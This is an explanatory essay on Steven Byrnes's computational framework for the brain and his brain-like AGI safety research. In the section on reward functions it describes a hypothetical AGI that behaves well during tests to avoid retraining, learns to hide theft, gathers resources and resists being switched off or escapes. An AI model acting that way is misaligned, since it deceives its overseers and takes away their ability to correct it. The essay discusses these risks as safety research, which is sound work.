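# Steven Byrnes's "My computational framework for the brain" and brain-like AGI

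## What the 2020 post claims about the brain

*My computational framework for the brain* is a 2020 essay by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. It sets out seven principles about how the brain computes. Byrnes wrote it while teaching himself neuroscience, and it brings together ideas from his earlier posts. Its underlying question is how a brain that can learn almost anything comes to want the particular things an animal needs, such as food, safety and company. Byrnes cares about the answer because engineers may one day build machines that learn the way brains do, and they will need a way to control what those machines want.

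The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The brainstem and hypothalamus lie far beneath it. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls functions such as breathing, while the hypothalamus is a small region that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from machine learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually begin by setting the weights to random values, which is called random initialisation. The untrained network produces noise, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a reward, a number computed by a reward function to score how well things are going. The system comes to favour whatever has led to high rewards. Byrnes uses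 AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do by itself what humans and human societies can do, and technical alignment to mean the task of building an AGI with the motivations its designers intended.

Byrnes wrote that he was painting a picture, and he did not try to prove his seven principles. He gave few references and remarked that the cognitive neuroscience literature contains nearly all of his claims along with their opposites. He thought the justification would have to be that every piece is plausible and that the pieces together explain everything known about psychology and neuroscience. A vague enough picture can pass that test and still be wrong, so it matters what each principle claims.

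### Two subsystems and an empty cortex

The first principle divides the brain into the neocortex and the subcortex. Byrnes attributes beliefs, goals, planning, understanding and every aspect of conscious awareness to the neocortex. He groups the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) and parts of the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum with the neocortex because they help with its calculations. He calls everything else the subcortex, which is chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

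This sounds like Paul MacLean's triune brain theory, which divided the brain into a reptilian part (the basal ganglia), a mammalian part (the limbic system) and a primate part (the neocortex). *Introduction to Neuroscience*, a set of notes on Stanford's website, lists that theory as discredited, and Byrnes agrees that most of it is wrong. He keeps its emphasis on the contrast between cortical and subcortical calculation but divides the brain differently. Byrnes argues that lizards have a pallium that does the same job as the mammalian cortex, so the learning part of the brain was not a late addition to a reptilian brain.

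The second claim is cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs, to a first approximation, the same general-purpose learning algorithm in parallel. Neuroscientists disagree about this, and Byrnes attaches two caveats. The first is that the algorithm's settings vary by region. Regions differ in their mix of neuron types and in how readily they form new connections, and he thinks any learning algorithm needs such tuning. For example, a person who has encountered the pattern "A, then B, then C" ten times will start to expect C after A and B. Whether two occurrences should be enough, and how much to trust a pattern that held 72 times and then failed twice, depends on how regular the domain is, so low-level vision and muscle control presumably need different settings.

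The other caveat is that the genome lays down a rough wiring diagram, which learning later refines. For example, the areas that move the toes start out strongly connected to the areas that receive information about where the toes are. A brain could learn that relationship without these initial connections, but it would take longer and might require conscious attention. Different regions also receive different training signals, and some may get no reward signal.

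One reader asked whether the word "uniform" still explains anything when so much is left to the genes. Byrnes replied that it depends on the question. Uniformity matters for forecasting AI. If a scientist worked out the exact algorithm of one cortical area, Byrnes would guess that superhuman AGI was "years but not decades" away, whereas a believer in many specialised modules would expect to repeat the discovery for each of them. But Byrnes said the shared algorithm is only a tiny first step towards explaining how an adult brain performs a given task.

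Byrnes's third and most contentious principle is that the cortex begins as a "blank slate". Like a randomly initialised neural network, it can't make correct predictions or do anything useful until it has learned from inputs, outputs and rewards. He also puts this more mildly, describing the cortex as a memory system. It may be an elaborate one, built to hold particular kinds of patterns and retrieve them in sophisticated ways, but it is no use to the animal until it has stored something. He thinks the subcortex, by contrast, is full of innate circuitry.

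Byrnes's main reason for thinking the cortex starts without innate knowledge is that he favours a theory on which it re-encodes its incoming signals by a pseudorandom process. If that is right, evolution could hardly have stored ready-made knowledge there, because there would be no way to predict which cells would come to represent what. He adds that people learn about rocket engine components without innate concepts for them, and asks why the cortex should not have worked that way from the start. He also went through a list of universal human instincts and newborn abilities and found none that required innate knowledge in the cortex. He can usually attribute instincts that look innate to the subcortex. For example, the mouse brainstem has a bird-detecting circuit wired directly to a circuit for running away.

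These reasons are suggestive at best. The pseudorandom encoding is a theory Byrnes likes, and a brain that can learn about rocket engines from scratch might still have started life with a few concepts. He also says he cannot see any other way for the algorithm to work, but that reflects his own understanding as much as it does the cortex.

### How the cortex thinks

Byrnes describes the algorithm as working with a large population of competing generative models. He uses the term for a piece of knowledge that predicts either which signals will reach the cortex or which other models will be active. The cortex builds an understanding of the world by favouring models whose predictions come true and discarding those that incoming data or other well-supported models contradict. It forms plans by also favouring models that predict more reward.

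Action fits the same scheme because the output lines to the muscles carry the same kind of signal as any other prediction. When a model predicts with high confidence that a certain output line will be active, that prediction is the command that activates it. However, a model can be favored for predicting reward as well as for being accurate, which creates a built-in tendency to wishful thinking. Byrnes thinks this is consistent with how people behave.

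The cortex can also combine models whose predictions do not conflict. For instance, it can join a "purple" model and a "jar" model into a "purple jar" model, which predicts that both are active. It can also string models together in time, X and then Y. Some combinations form hierarchies. For example, a model for the printed number "85" predicts an "8" beside a "5", and the "8" in turn predicts certain contours. In other combinations, neither model sits above the other, as with "is a bird" and "is flying", which each make the other somewhat more likely. To find a set of models that fit together, the cortex uses a process that Byrnes compares to belief propagation, a method in which linked variables pass probabilities back and forth until they settle. He told a reader that trying to imagine someone dancing while stationary lets one feel the incompatible predictions conflict.

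Much of this resembles predictive coding, the theory associated with Karl Friston and Andy Clark that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. Byrnes acknowledges the similarity, but he stresses many competing models where those writers describe a single prior, and he applies his account only to the cortex. He concedes that both may be differences of emphasis. The deeper disagreement is about movement. Some predictive-coding theorists treat it as a founding principle that predicting the position of one's arm and commanding the arm to move are literally the same thing. Byrnes thinks the two coincide only in some parts of the cortex, in some cases, and after a period of learning, as a by-product of the algorithm.

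The fourth principle covers a good deal about how models compete and combine, but very little about how they arise. A reader soon asked where the new "derivative" model comes from when a student first hears of the derivative in calculus. Byrnes answered that, as far as he could tell, nobody knows, though he could point to published work on how a brain might memorise sequences and to several candidate mechanisms for the rest.

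### The loan shark

The fifth principle is that the subcortex steers the cortex towards behaviour that helps the animal survive and reproduce, mainly by sending it rewards at the right moments. This steering is needed because a system that only predicts has no particular reason to eat or avoid cliffs. On this view, evolution built reward calculations into the subcortex, and without them people would not consistently put their intelligence to useful ends such as eating well or forming friendships.

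In a sketch Byrnes gave a reader, every model in the frontal lobe has some number of "reward-prediction points", and the brain predicts reward by adding up the points of the active models. All the active models gain points if the reward is higher than predicted and lose points if it is lower. When the model "I eat a cookie" has many points, counting those of the further models it activates, we say that the person wants a cookie.

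All this assumes that the subcortex issues the right rewards, and the sixth principle explains why that is difficult. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine having just lost a large bet and being unable to repay a loan shark. The subcortex ought to respond with a negative reward, but it has no concept of a bet, a debt, a payment or a loan shark. Those concepts exist only in the world-model that the cortex has learned, and the cortex is a black box to the subcortex. If the cortex really began empty, evolution had no "debt" cell to which it could attach a penalty.

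Part of the solution is that the subcortex receives its own sensory input. Information from the eyes goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and touch, smell and pain have similar parallel routes. The cortex fits these signals into an open-ended model of the world, while the subcortex checks them for a short, fixed list of things that mattered in evolution, including faces, speech sounds, spiders, snakes, great heights and certain tastes. Even crude detectors can shape what the cortex learns and pursues. If the midbrain turns a baby's eyes towards anything face-like, the baby's cortex will spend a lot of time learning about faces. If the subcortex also provides a reward whenever a face is in view, the cortex will work out ways to find more of them.

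But a debt doesn't resemble anything on the list. For such cases, Byrnes proposes that the subcortex reads the cortex's outputs, which reflect what a person imagines and remembers as well as what is happening. The subcortex can also train the cortex to make those outputs more informative. If it rewards cringing just before pain arrives, the cortex will come to favour pain-predicting models that also send out a command to cringe. Later, when the person imagines pain, or sees someone else suffering and simulates it, the cortex sends out a weak version of the same command, which the subcortex can detect and react to. On this account, when the debtor pictures what the loan shark's men will do to him, his cortex would send out a faint command to cringe, and a circuit that contains nothing about money would register an approaching injury.

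Byrnes claims originality only for treating the steering of the cortex as a problem that needs solving. He had seen no one else in the literature do so, and he considered it the most important and urgent problem in neuroscience. Anyone who builds a cortex-like AI will face the same difficulty as the subcortex, because the reward signal has to refer to learned concepts that nobody wrote down.

In the seventh principle, Byrnes regrets that so little is known about the subcortical algorithms. He does not expect them to be deep, and he thinks a machine learning expert could program an equivalent of any one of them today if someone could say what it does. The difficulty is that they do many unrelated jobs, from flinching at projectiles to the various social instincts. Fewer researchers work on these regions, which are less glamorous than the cortex and too far from the skull for some recording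 methods, such as EEG. Byrnes wants the field to work out the subcortex first and the cortex second. He later added "if at all" to the part about the cortex, because understanding steering better might show that nobody could keep a brain-like AGI under control.

### Reception and second thoughts

LessWrong added the essay to its curated list, with a note describing this kind of thinking as very important and extremely difficult and acknowledging that useful lessons might prove hard to extract from it.

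One early commenter found Byrnes's posts on the cortex among the most exciting of the year, but was frustrated that he listed candidate answers far more often than he explained why they were better than the closest alternatives. Byrnes replied that he was still trying to find one working model of the brain and did not have several to choose between.

He then offered an analogy in which aliens drop a fully trained image classifier on a world without machine learning. Nine in ten scientists take it apart and catalogue its pieces, such as one that detects corners and another that detects red circles on a green background. Their work never ends and produces no overall theory. The other scientists say the classifier works because a simple procedure trained it on labelled pictures, and they study that procedure. Byrnes argued that both groups are right, so the second cannot make its case by refuting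 the first.

This story helps explain what kind of explanation Byrnes prefers, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. He assumes in the story that training produced the classifier, while the dispute is about whether learning produced everything useful in the cortex. Byrnes acknowledged that the comparison was a little unfair to those who see the brain as a set of modules, given the innate wiring diagram.

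LessWrong members judged the essay again in the site's annual review, where they vote on how well posts more than a year old have held up. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that members nominated 400 posts, that 121 received the written review required to reach the final round, and that 211 people cast 2,877 votes. Byrnes's essay was among the finalists. *2020 Review Article*, a survey of the year's better-supported posts, placed it under alignment, next to two of his companion pieces on how the brain steers itself. The essay is not among the 43 listed in *Book Launch*, the announcement of the printed selection, though one by Alex Zhu on whether the neocortex is uniform is. The editors also chose for length and fit, so the omission is weak evidence of what voters thought.

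In a 2022 self-review of the post, Byrnes wrote that he felt "only slightly embarrassed to have my name associated with it". Some of his changes to the framework were to names. He replaced "blank slate" with "learning from scratch" because the old phrase suggested that genes put nothing into the cortex. In his later post *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he stresses that genes supply the learning algorithms, among other things. He also replaced "neocortex" and "subcortex" with the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem, and now assigns each part of the brain according to whether it learns from scratch. This moved the amygdala, which the 2020 post had listed with the subcortex, to the Learning Subsystem.

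Byrnes also changed his mind about more basic points. He still believed in cortical uniformity, at least in the weak sense that someone who fully understood one part of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding any other, but he now considered learning from scratch central instead. He would have dropped "planning by probabilistic inference", the essay's label for treating one's own actions as things to predict, because he had come to think the brain's method was mostly different. He also withdrew a suggestion about how the subcortex might register depression.

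In his broadest correction, Byrnes wrote that readers can safely assume he described "reward" wrongly in at least some respect wherever it appears in the essay. This affects part of the fourth principle and nearly all of the fifth and sixth. The loan-shark problem remains, because it depends only on the cortex having learned its concepts. But Byrnes now thought that the proposed solution, rewarding the cortex for cringing, was probably not the right mechanism, and his later work instead uses learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors.

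## How the framework became a theory of brain-like AGI safety

Byrnes rebuilt the framework in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a fifteen-post series he published in early 2022 and last revised in January 2026. About half of the series is neuroscience. The rest covers how people could safely use a brain-like AGI, his name for a hypothetical AGI that learns and plans on principles similar to the brain's.

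Much of the 2020 essay survives in the series, including the loan-shark problem, but Byrnes now separates the two subsystems by whether they learn from scratch. In the third post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It includes the amygdala and the cerebellum, which he had counted as subcortex in his April 2020 post *Inner alignment in the brain*.

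Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", a programmer's term for code that carries out specific practical rules, such as which form to attach to a Californian tax return. One innate rule produces goosebumps in the cold, and another triggers alarm at the edge of a precipice. Other rules set rewards, and he argues that this is why broadly similar learning algorithms lead a squirrel to bury nuts and a person to seek status.

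The amygdala's change of sides matters because Byrnes now places some of the Thought Assessors there.

### Thought Assessors

A Thought Assessor is a learned circuit that predicts one particular Steering Subsystem signal. Suppose a golfer hears someone shout "fore", and half a second later a ball hits him in the face. The impact triggers an innate flinch. The Thought Assessor for flinching receives a copy of the flinch signal and a broad sample of cortical activity from just beforehand. It strengthens its connections from cortical cells that tend to fire shortly before a flinch. Eventually the shout alone makes the golfer flinch, in time to protect his face.

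In an invented numerical example of this learning, the circuit's output ranges from 0, when it predicts no flinch, to 1, when it predicts a certain one. With a learning rate of 0.5, each trial moves the output halfway to the correct answer. The response to the shout starts at 0. The first blow raises it to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, the second to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.875. If the ball misses the fourth time, the correct answer is 0 and the output drops to 0.4375.

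Because the circuit takes its input from the cortex, it can respond to anything the cortex has learned to represent. The cue might be a shout, the knowledge that one is on a golf course, or the memory of a room with a low ceiling, and an innate detector can't use such cues. The debtor's fear fits the same scheme. If past injuries have trained a Thought Assessor on the cortical activity that precedes pain, picturing the loan shark's men will revive some of that activity, and the Steering Subsystem will receive a signal it can act on.

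In 2020 Byrnes proposed that the subcortex rewards the cortex for cringing before pain. A reward indicates only how well an output turned out, so the learner has to find a better one by trial and error. But the flinch signal shows what the output should have been, so a circuit can learn from it much faster. Learning from correct answers is called supervised learning.

A flinch predictor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes extends the idea to predictions such as "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes". To do this, he connects the predictor and the Steering Subsystem in a loop that can work in two modes.

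In "override" mode, the Steering Subsystem has independent evidence, such as food on the tongue, and sets the signal to match it, regardless of the predictor's output. The predictor then learns from the difference, which is again supervised learning. In "defer-to-predictor" mode, the Steering Subsystem has no such evidence and uses the predictor's output as the actual signal, so the mouth waters if the output calls for saliva. The predictor is then trained on its own output from a moment later, so the only error it can learn from is a change in that output over time.

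The core of temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, is moving each estimate towards the next one. Suppose the sight of a full plate already produces an output of 0.8 for eating, while walking into the kitchen produces 0. With the same learning rate as before, one walk that leads to a full plate raises the kitchen's value to 0.4, before any food reaches the tongue. Repetition can extend the expectation to even earlier steps. A false expectation can also sustain itself for a time, because the predictor's output makes the mouth water, but an override eventually corrects it.

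One Thought Assessor predicts valence, which Byrnes uses to mean the signal with which the Steering Subsystem endorses or rejects whatever the cortex is currently thinking. Reinforcement learning researchers would call this Thought Assessor a critic. An action goes ahead if the idea for it gets positive valence. Hundreds of other Thought Assessors make what Byrnes calls visceral predictions, about reactions such as salivation, nausea and flinching.

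### The salt-starved rats

Byrnes was already moving towards this account in November 2020, when he wrote about an experiment on rats. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that led into their mouths. Each time a certain metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, the tubes then delivered a pulse of water about three times as salty as the sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third by nothing.

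After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, some of the old aversion returned.

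In Byrnes's retellings, the rats change almost as soon as they receive the injection, but they actually had a night to develop the appetite, and the immediate change was in how they treated the lever. His argument still holds, because the rats approached the lever before any of them had experienced the salty water as pleasant.

Every experience with that lever had given the rats a reason to avoid it. A system that learns values only from past rewards would have had to taste the salt again before it came to value the lever. Evolution could not have built in an attraction to the lever either, since the researchers chose it arbitrarily. Byrnes's *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) therefore combines the rats' learned knowledge that the lever meant salt with an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. The puzzle is how an innate rule about salt could apply to a lever.

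Byrnes considered three answers. One was that the cortex already predicts every signal it receives, so evolution only had to connect the salt prediction to the subcortex. Another was the scheme from the framework essay, with salt in place of pain: the subcortex rewards the cortex for sending a special signal whenever it tastes salt. He noticed that the cortex might then learn to send the signal whenever the body was short of salt, whether or not it was thinking about salt, and he couldn't see what would stop it. His favourite was a separate circuit, essentially a Thought Assessor, that learns under the supervision of the taste buds which cortical patterns precede the taste of salt.

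Byrnes later marked the post as deprecated and directed readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). There he proposes that the sight of the lever led the Thought Assessors to predict salt both before and after the injections. In his account, the injections changed the bodily state, so the Steering Subsystem responded to the same prediction with positive valence. If he is right, an innate circuit can simultaneously reverse the value of everything that predicts salt, without relearning.

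Robinson and Berridge agree that the brain recomputes the cue's value on the spot, from a memory of the taste and the current state of the body, but they don't divide this work between subsystems as Byrnes does. In a separate group of rats, they measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, and found the largest increase in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Activity in a region could reflect prediction, valuation or preparation for movement, so the measurements don't show that the hypothalamus or brainstem recomputed the value.

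In his 2024 post, Byrnes also suggests another explanation. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their ordinary food must have tasted a little salty. Their valence predictor might have learned from this that salt is good when they need it, then generalized to a much stronger salty taste. He thinks this explanation is less likely but worth testing.

He also has to account for an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to be evidence against his view. While hungry, rats learned that pressing a lever gave sugar water and pulling a chain gave food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Rats surely have an innate rule about drinking when thirsty, yet without that experience it didn't lead them to favor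 the lever.

Byrnes mainly attributes this to delay. In the salt experiment, the liquid arrived the instant the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever and then walk to the drink. He suggests that visceral predictions fade when the outcome is even a few seconds and a few steps away, while valence predictions extend much further ahead. Dickinson gave an example from a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and vomited that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon and felt sick only when he got close enough to see it.

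In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because after such a morning even the distant idea of watermelon would make a person feel sick. He offers possible fixes, including several nausea predictors that train one another. The theory has so many adjustable parts that it could probably have explained the opposite results too. The rat experiments make his mechanism plausible but don't strongly favour it over the alternatives, and Byrnes himself ranks experiments of this kind low as evidence about the brain.

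### Why the reward function matters

The rat result is encouraging for engineers because evolution gave the rats a goal that worked the first time they needed it and that applied to a concept they had learned themselves. Someone building an AGI would like to give it concern for human beings in the same way.

Byrnes describes the human brain as running a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines. Such a system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible plans, and chooses plans that should bring reward according to that model. Its goals ultimately come from the reward function. Byrnes points out that if programmers permanently set the reward to zero in MuZero, a game-playing program, it will make random moves forever and won't develop a goal such as justice on its own.

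Programmers would have to write the reward function of a brain-like AGI, and they could give it any drives they chose. Byrnes sorts these drives into three groups in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence to develop, so he expects every AGI to have them. The other human drives, including those behind love and guilt, will be absent unless someone works out how they operate and persuades developers to include them. The third group is drives unlike those of any animal, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance, and he expects developers to use these by default.

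If developers rewarded an AGI for a rising bank balance, it would learn a great deal about people, because people affect bank balances. But nothing in its reward would make it care about their welfare for its own sake, so it would help or harm them depending on the effect on the account. Over a long enough period, it would also increase the balance more by gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same steps help with almost any long-term goal.

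Byrnes argues that an intelligent system could understand people without coming to care about them. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. The comparison supports his claim, but it is weaker evidence of how a machine with wholly alien drives would behave, since sociopaths share most human drives and live among people who can punish them.

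Engineers today often correct a bad reward function by trial and error: they train a system, inspect its behaviour, change the reward if the system has found an unwanted way to score points, and train it again. Byrnes argues that this stops working once the system is a capable planner that understands its situation. If it wants money and expects to be retrained when its programmers see it steal, it has a reason to behave well during tests, so good results no longer distinguish it from a system that cares about people. Penalising the thefts that programmers detect may only teach it to hide theft better. If it escapes, they may be unable to retrain it.

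Byrnes grants that weaker versions may reveal the problem early. But in the scenario behind *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which he posted in July 2026, the programmers already know that their AGI is ruthless and still don't know what to write instead.

Being able to read the system's goals directly from its internals would help, and Byrnes supports research on this, but he doubts that it would be enough. A brain-like AGI would have millions of unlabeled learned concepts, some as hard to put into words as a good salesman's instincts. These concepts would also keep changing as the AGI learned, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to inspect them again while less careful competitors carried on.

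Another idea is to give an AGI a controlled "childhood", with good company and carefully chosen experiences. But its drives determine which lessons it takes from those experiences, and a brain-like AGI would keep learning throughout its use, revising its beliefs and desires. Its upbringing would therefore be a small and shrinking share of what shaped it. A good childhood might still help if later rewards kept reinforcing what the AGI had learned from it.

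### Two routes and the social drives

In the series, Byrnes describes two routes to an AGI with acceptable motives. In "Controlled AGI", designers decide what the AGI should want, such as to do whatever its supervisor asks, and try to give it that goal. In "Social-instinct AGI", designers build in drives modelled on those behind human compassion and friendship, and the AGI's particular goals develop from those drives. Because the designers would not have chosen each goal, their confidence in its motives would depend on understanding the drives.

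He is now much more pessimistic about the first route. In the 2026 notes he writes that he does not know how to make a complicated goal, expressed in ordinary language, the motive of a brain-like AGI. The second route starts from the fact that some people already have good motives. If humans can bring about a good future, he reasons, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too. This argument depends heavily on how human-like the AGI is, and an AGI would have neither a human body nor a human upbringing and might have far more power than any person.

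To follow this route, programmers would need to know how human social drives work. Byrnes published a first sketch of how they work in 2024 and developed it in 2025 around two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend's feelings are about oneself. It makes people want their friends to like and admire them. It also gives rise to pride and a self-image, because people can imagine admirers who are absent or even fictional. Both drives turn to spite when the other person is an enemy, a response Byrnes would prefer to leave out of an AGI.

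In 2025 he also called for a field of "reward function design" to study which reward functions produce which motives. Programmers usually reward a game-playing system for points won, which they can count without looking inside it. Sympathy Reward depends on what the system believes about someone else's feelings, so a programmer would need a way to identify the AGI's learned concepts for human emotions and the cues that show it is thinking about a person. Byrnes leans towards having people find and label the emotion concepts, but there is no full model of human emotions to guide them.

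Even if programmers solved this, Sympathy Reward alone could still produce a disaster, because an AGI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might keep everyone permanently drugged. Byrnes considers Approval Reward as a counterweight, since pride in being honest and respectful can restrain a person even when breaking the rules would do some good. In his notes, he then examines how the combination might fail, partly through imagined arguments between an optimist and a pessimist.

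One danger is that the AGI sympathizes with the wrong things. It might care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Another danger is that decency may depend on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding him out, but a superintelligence might never have to worry about that. He also notices, however, that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, while he will happily annoy people in public if he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it forms in a particular way.

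The two drives might also not stay in balance. An AGI that respected social norms but also wanted to maximise pleasure could gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist replies that a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so some setting in between should work. That doesn't follow, because any setting strong enough to matter might also dominate eventually. Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that he doesn't know the right setting.

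A further problem is how an AGI would come to take pride in honesty. Byrnes imagines a man, Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur, either because people he admires love wine or because he loves wine himself and comes to admire others who do. An AGI that took the first path would seek the approval of particular people, and Byrnes thinks it would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He prefers the second path, in which an AGI that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He says this resembles his own temperament, but that the mechanism is still hazy to him.

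Even a good starting point might not last. If programmers keep updating the AGI's visceral reactions from fresh labels of good and bad, new technology will eventually bring situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop updating, the AGI's understanding will keep changing until the old lessons lose their meaning. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards continued updating because human societies already live with it.

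Byrnes's preferred plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would study how to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence and discuss the options with people. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that the other plans he can think of seem worse. People might reject unwelcome advice even if the AGI were honest and correct. He intends to study human personality next, hoping to learn how differences in innate drives lead some adults to seek the truth and others to tell people what they want to hear.

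## Does the cortex learn from scratch? Neuroscientists and the evidence

Byrnes's plans for a safe AGI depend on his theory of the brain being roughly right. The theory combines three claims that people often confuse with one another: cortical uniformity, learning from scratch in the cortex, and the idea that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the goals.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says that evolution could have put 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex, and the cortex would still learn from scratch. The hypothalamus could also set goals for a cortex that had plenty of innate knowledge. The one link is between uniformity and learning from scratch. If all parts of an adult cortex run one algorithm, Byrnes can't see what except learning could have made them different enough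 to handle vision, language and planning.

Byrnes's later work relies most on learning from scratch, because the loan-shark problem depends on it.

### One algorithm or many

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed cortical uniformity in 1978. The areas for hearing, touch, movement and language have much the same layers, cell types and internal connections, so he suggested that they all perform the same operation. In his view, an area becomes visual or motor because of what it connects to. Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea in his book *On Intelligence*.

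Alex Zhu's essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020) collects evidence for cortical uniformity. When experimenters routed signals from the eyes of infant ferrets to the auditory cortex, that tissue developed into a working visual system. Blind people use their visual cortex to read Braille. A man who lost the left half of his brain at age five later finished college and held a steady job.

Zhu also considers a rival explanation, that the cortex holds several ready-made programs and switches on whichever suits the incoming signals. Deep learning led Zhu to prefer a single algorithm, because one general method had learned to classify images, synthesise speech and play Go. This shows that one algorithm can do very different jobs, which many people had doubted, but it is only indirect evidence about the cortex.

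Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, argue against uniformity. They point out that after forty years neuroscientists still could not agree on what the common computation was. They suggest that the cortex contains many kinds of building block. Sensory areas might be rich in circuits for recognising patterns, while the prefrontal cortex might have circuits for holding information in mind and for "variable binding" (tying a placeholder such as "subject" to whatever word fills it).

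Cortical tissue does vary between regions. One class of cell makes up about 75% of the inhibitory cells in the primary visual cortex, but a different class is the most common in the prefrontal cortex. The main excitatory cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny protrusions that receive signals, as those in primary visual areas.

Marcus and colleagues also find the ferret experiments unconvincing. Researchers had rerouted vision only to other primary sensory areas, which might well share a pattern recogniser. The auditory cortex kept some of its original properties, and the resulting vision had defects. Nobody appeared to have published a successful attempt to reroute vision to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. The case of the man with half a brain is open to a similar doubt, since the right hemisphere has a counterpart for most areas of the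 left and might not have had to turn one kind of tissue into another.

Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, went through their table of ten computations and argued that his framework's algorithm could handle them all. He illustrated variable binding with the sentence "You jump". A model for "you" predicts that a "noun" model is active, a model for "jump" predicts a "verb", and a further model joins a noun to the verb that follows it. He admitted that he hadn't thought about this in any depth, and he later added a warning that the post contains mistakes. He did not build anything to test this sketch.

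Byrnes still attributes such differences in tissue to different settings. His best argument is that the six-layered cortex changes gradually into an older, three-layered kind. If the two ran unrelated algorithms, evolution would have had to pass through a series of useful programs to get from one to the other, and he thinks no such series could connect, say, a sorting program to a logic solver. This counts against a cortex made of entirely unrelated programs. But Byrnes doesn't limit how much the settings can vary, so much of what Marcus and colleagues call different building blocks could count as different settings.

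Byrnes's practical test of uniformity is how far understanding one area would help a researcher understand the others. Sevilla and Villalobos put a similar question to neuroscientists in *Survey on cortical uniformity* (2021), after Byrnes commented on its design. They wrote to 135 invited speakers from two conferences and received six replies.

All six respondents thought that even a rough understanding of the cortex would require an in-depth study of each area. The other option was that understanding one area would give "an almost complete picture" of the rest, which is a stronger view than Byrnes holds. Respondents preferred, by 3 to 1, the view that each area has its own diverse building blocks over the view that a few simple structures repeat throughout. They also held, by 4 to 1, that the genome directly specifies only the location, extent and general connections of the areas, not how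 each one processes information. One expert declined to choose on these last two questions.

If neuroscientists were evenly divided, a random four would split 3 to 1 or more unevenly five times in eight, and a random five would split 4 to 1 or more unevenly three times in eight. Only the unanimous answer would be surprising, because it would occur one time in 32. Even that calculation assumes that the six who replied were typical of the 129 who didn't, and Sevilla and Villalobos did not consider the six a representative sample.

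Recordings from mice don't settle the question either. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a preprint by Lorenzo Posani, Liam Paninski, Stefano Fusi and colleagues. They analysed activity in 43 cortical regions while mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. Outside the primary sensory areas, the neurons within a region did not fall into distinct functional types. Clusters appeared only when the team compared one region with another.

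This result is a problem for anyone who expects the cortex to contain many kinds of specialist cell. It is less of a problem for Marcus and colleagues, because their building blocks are circuits, which could consist of cells that each do several things. It also isn't evidence about learning from scratch, because the mice already knew the task and the recordings can't show what their neurons did at birth.

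### What a newborn's cortex contains

Byrnes found it surprisingly hard to learn what neuroscientists think about learning from scratch, because few of them ask the question. He says the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed the idea for the cortex, and that Dileep George, who builds brain-inspired AI, probably would. Hawkins comes close to endorsing it in *On Intelligence*, where he writes that people are "not born with knowledge of language, houses, or music". Byrnes thinks *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, is closest to his own view. It divides the brain into hard-wired and soft-wired domains along a similar boundary.

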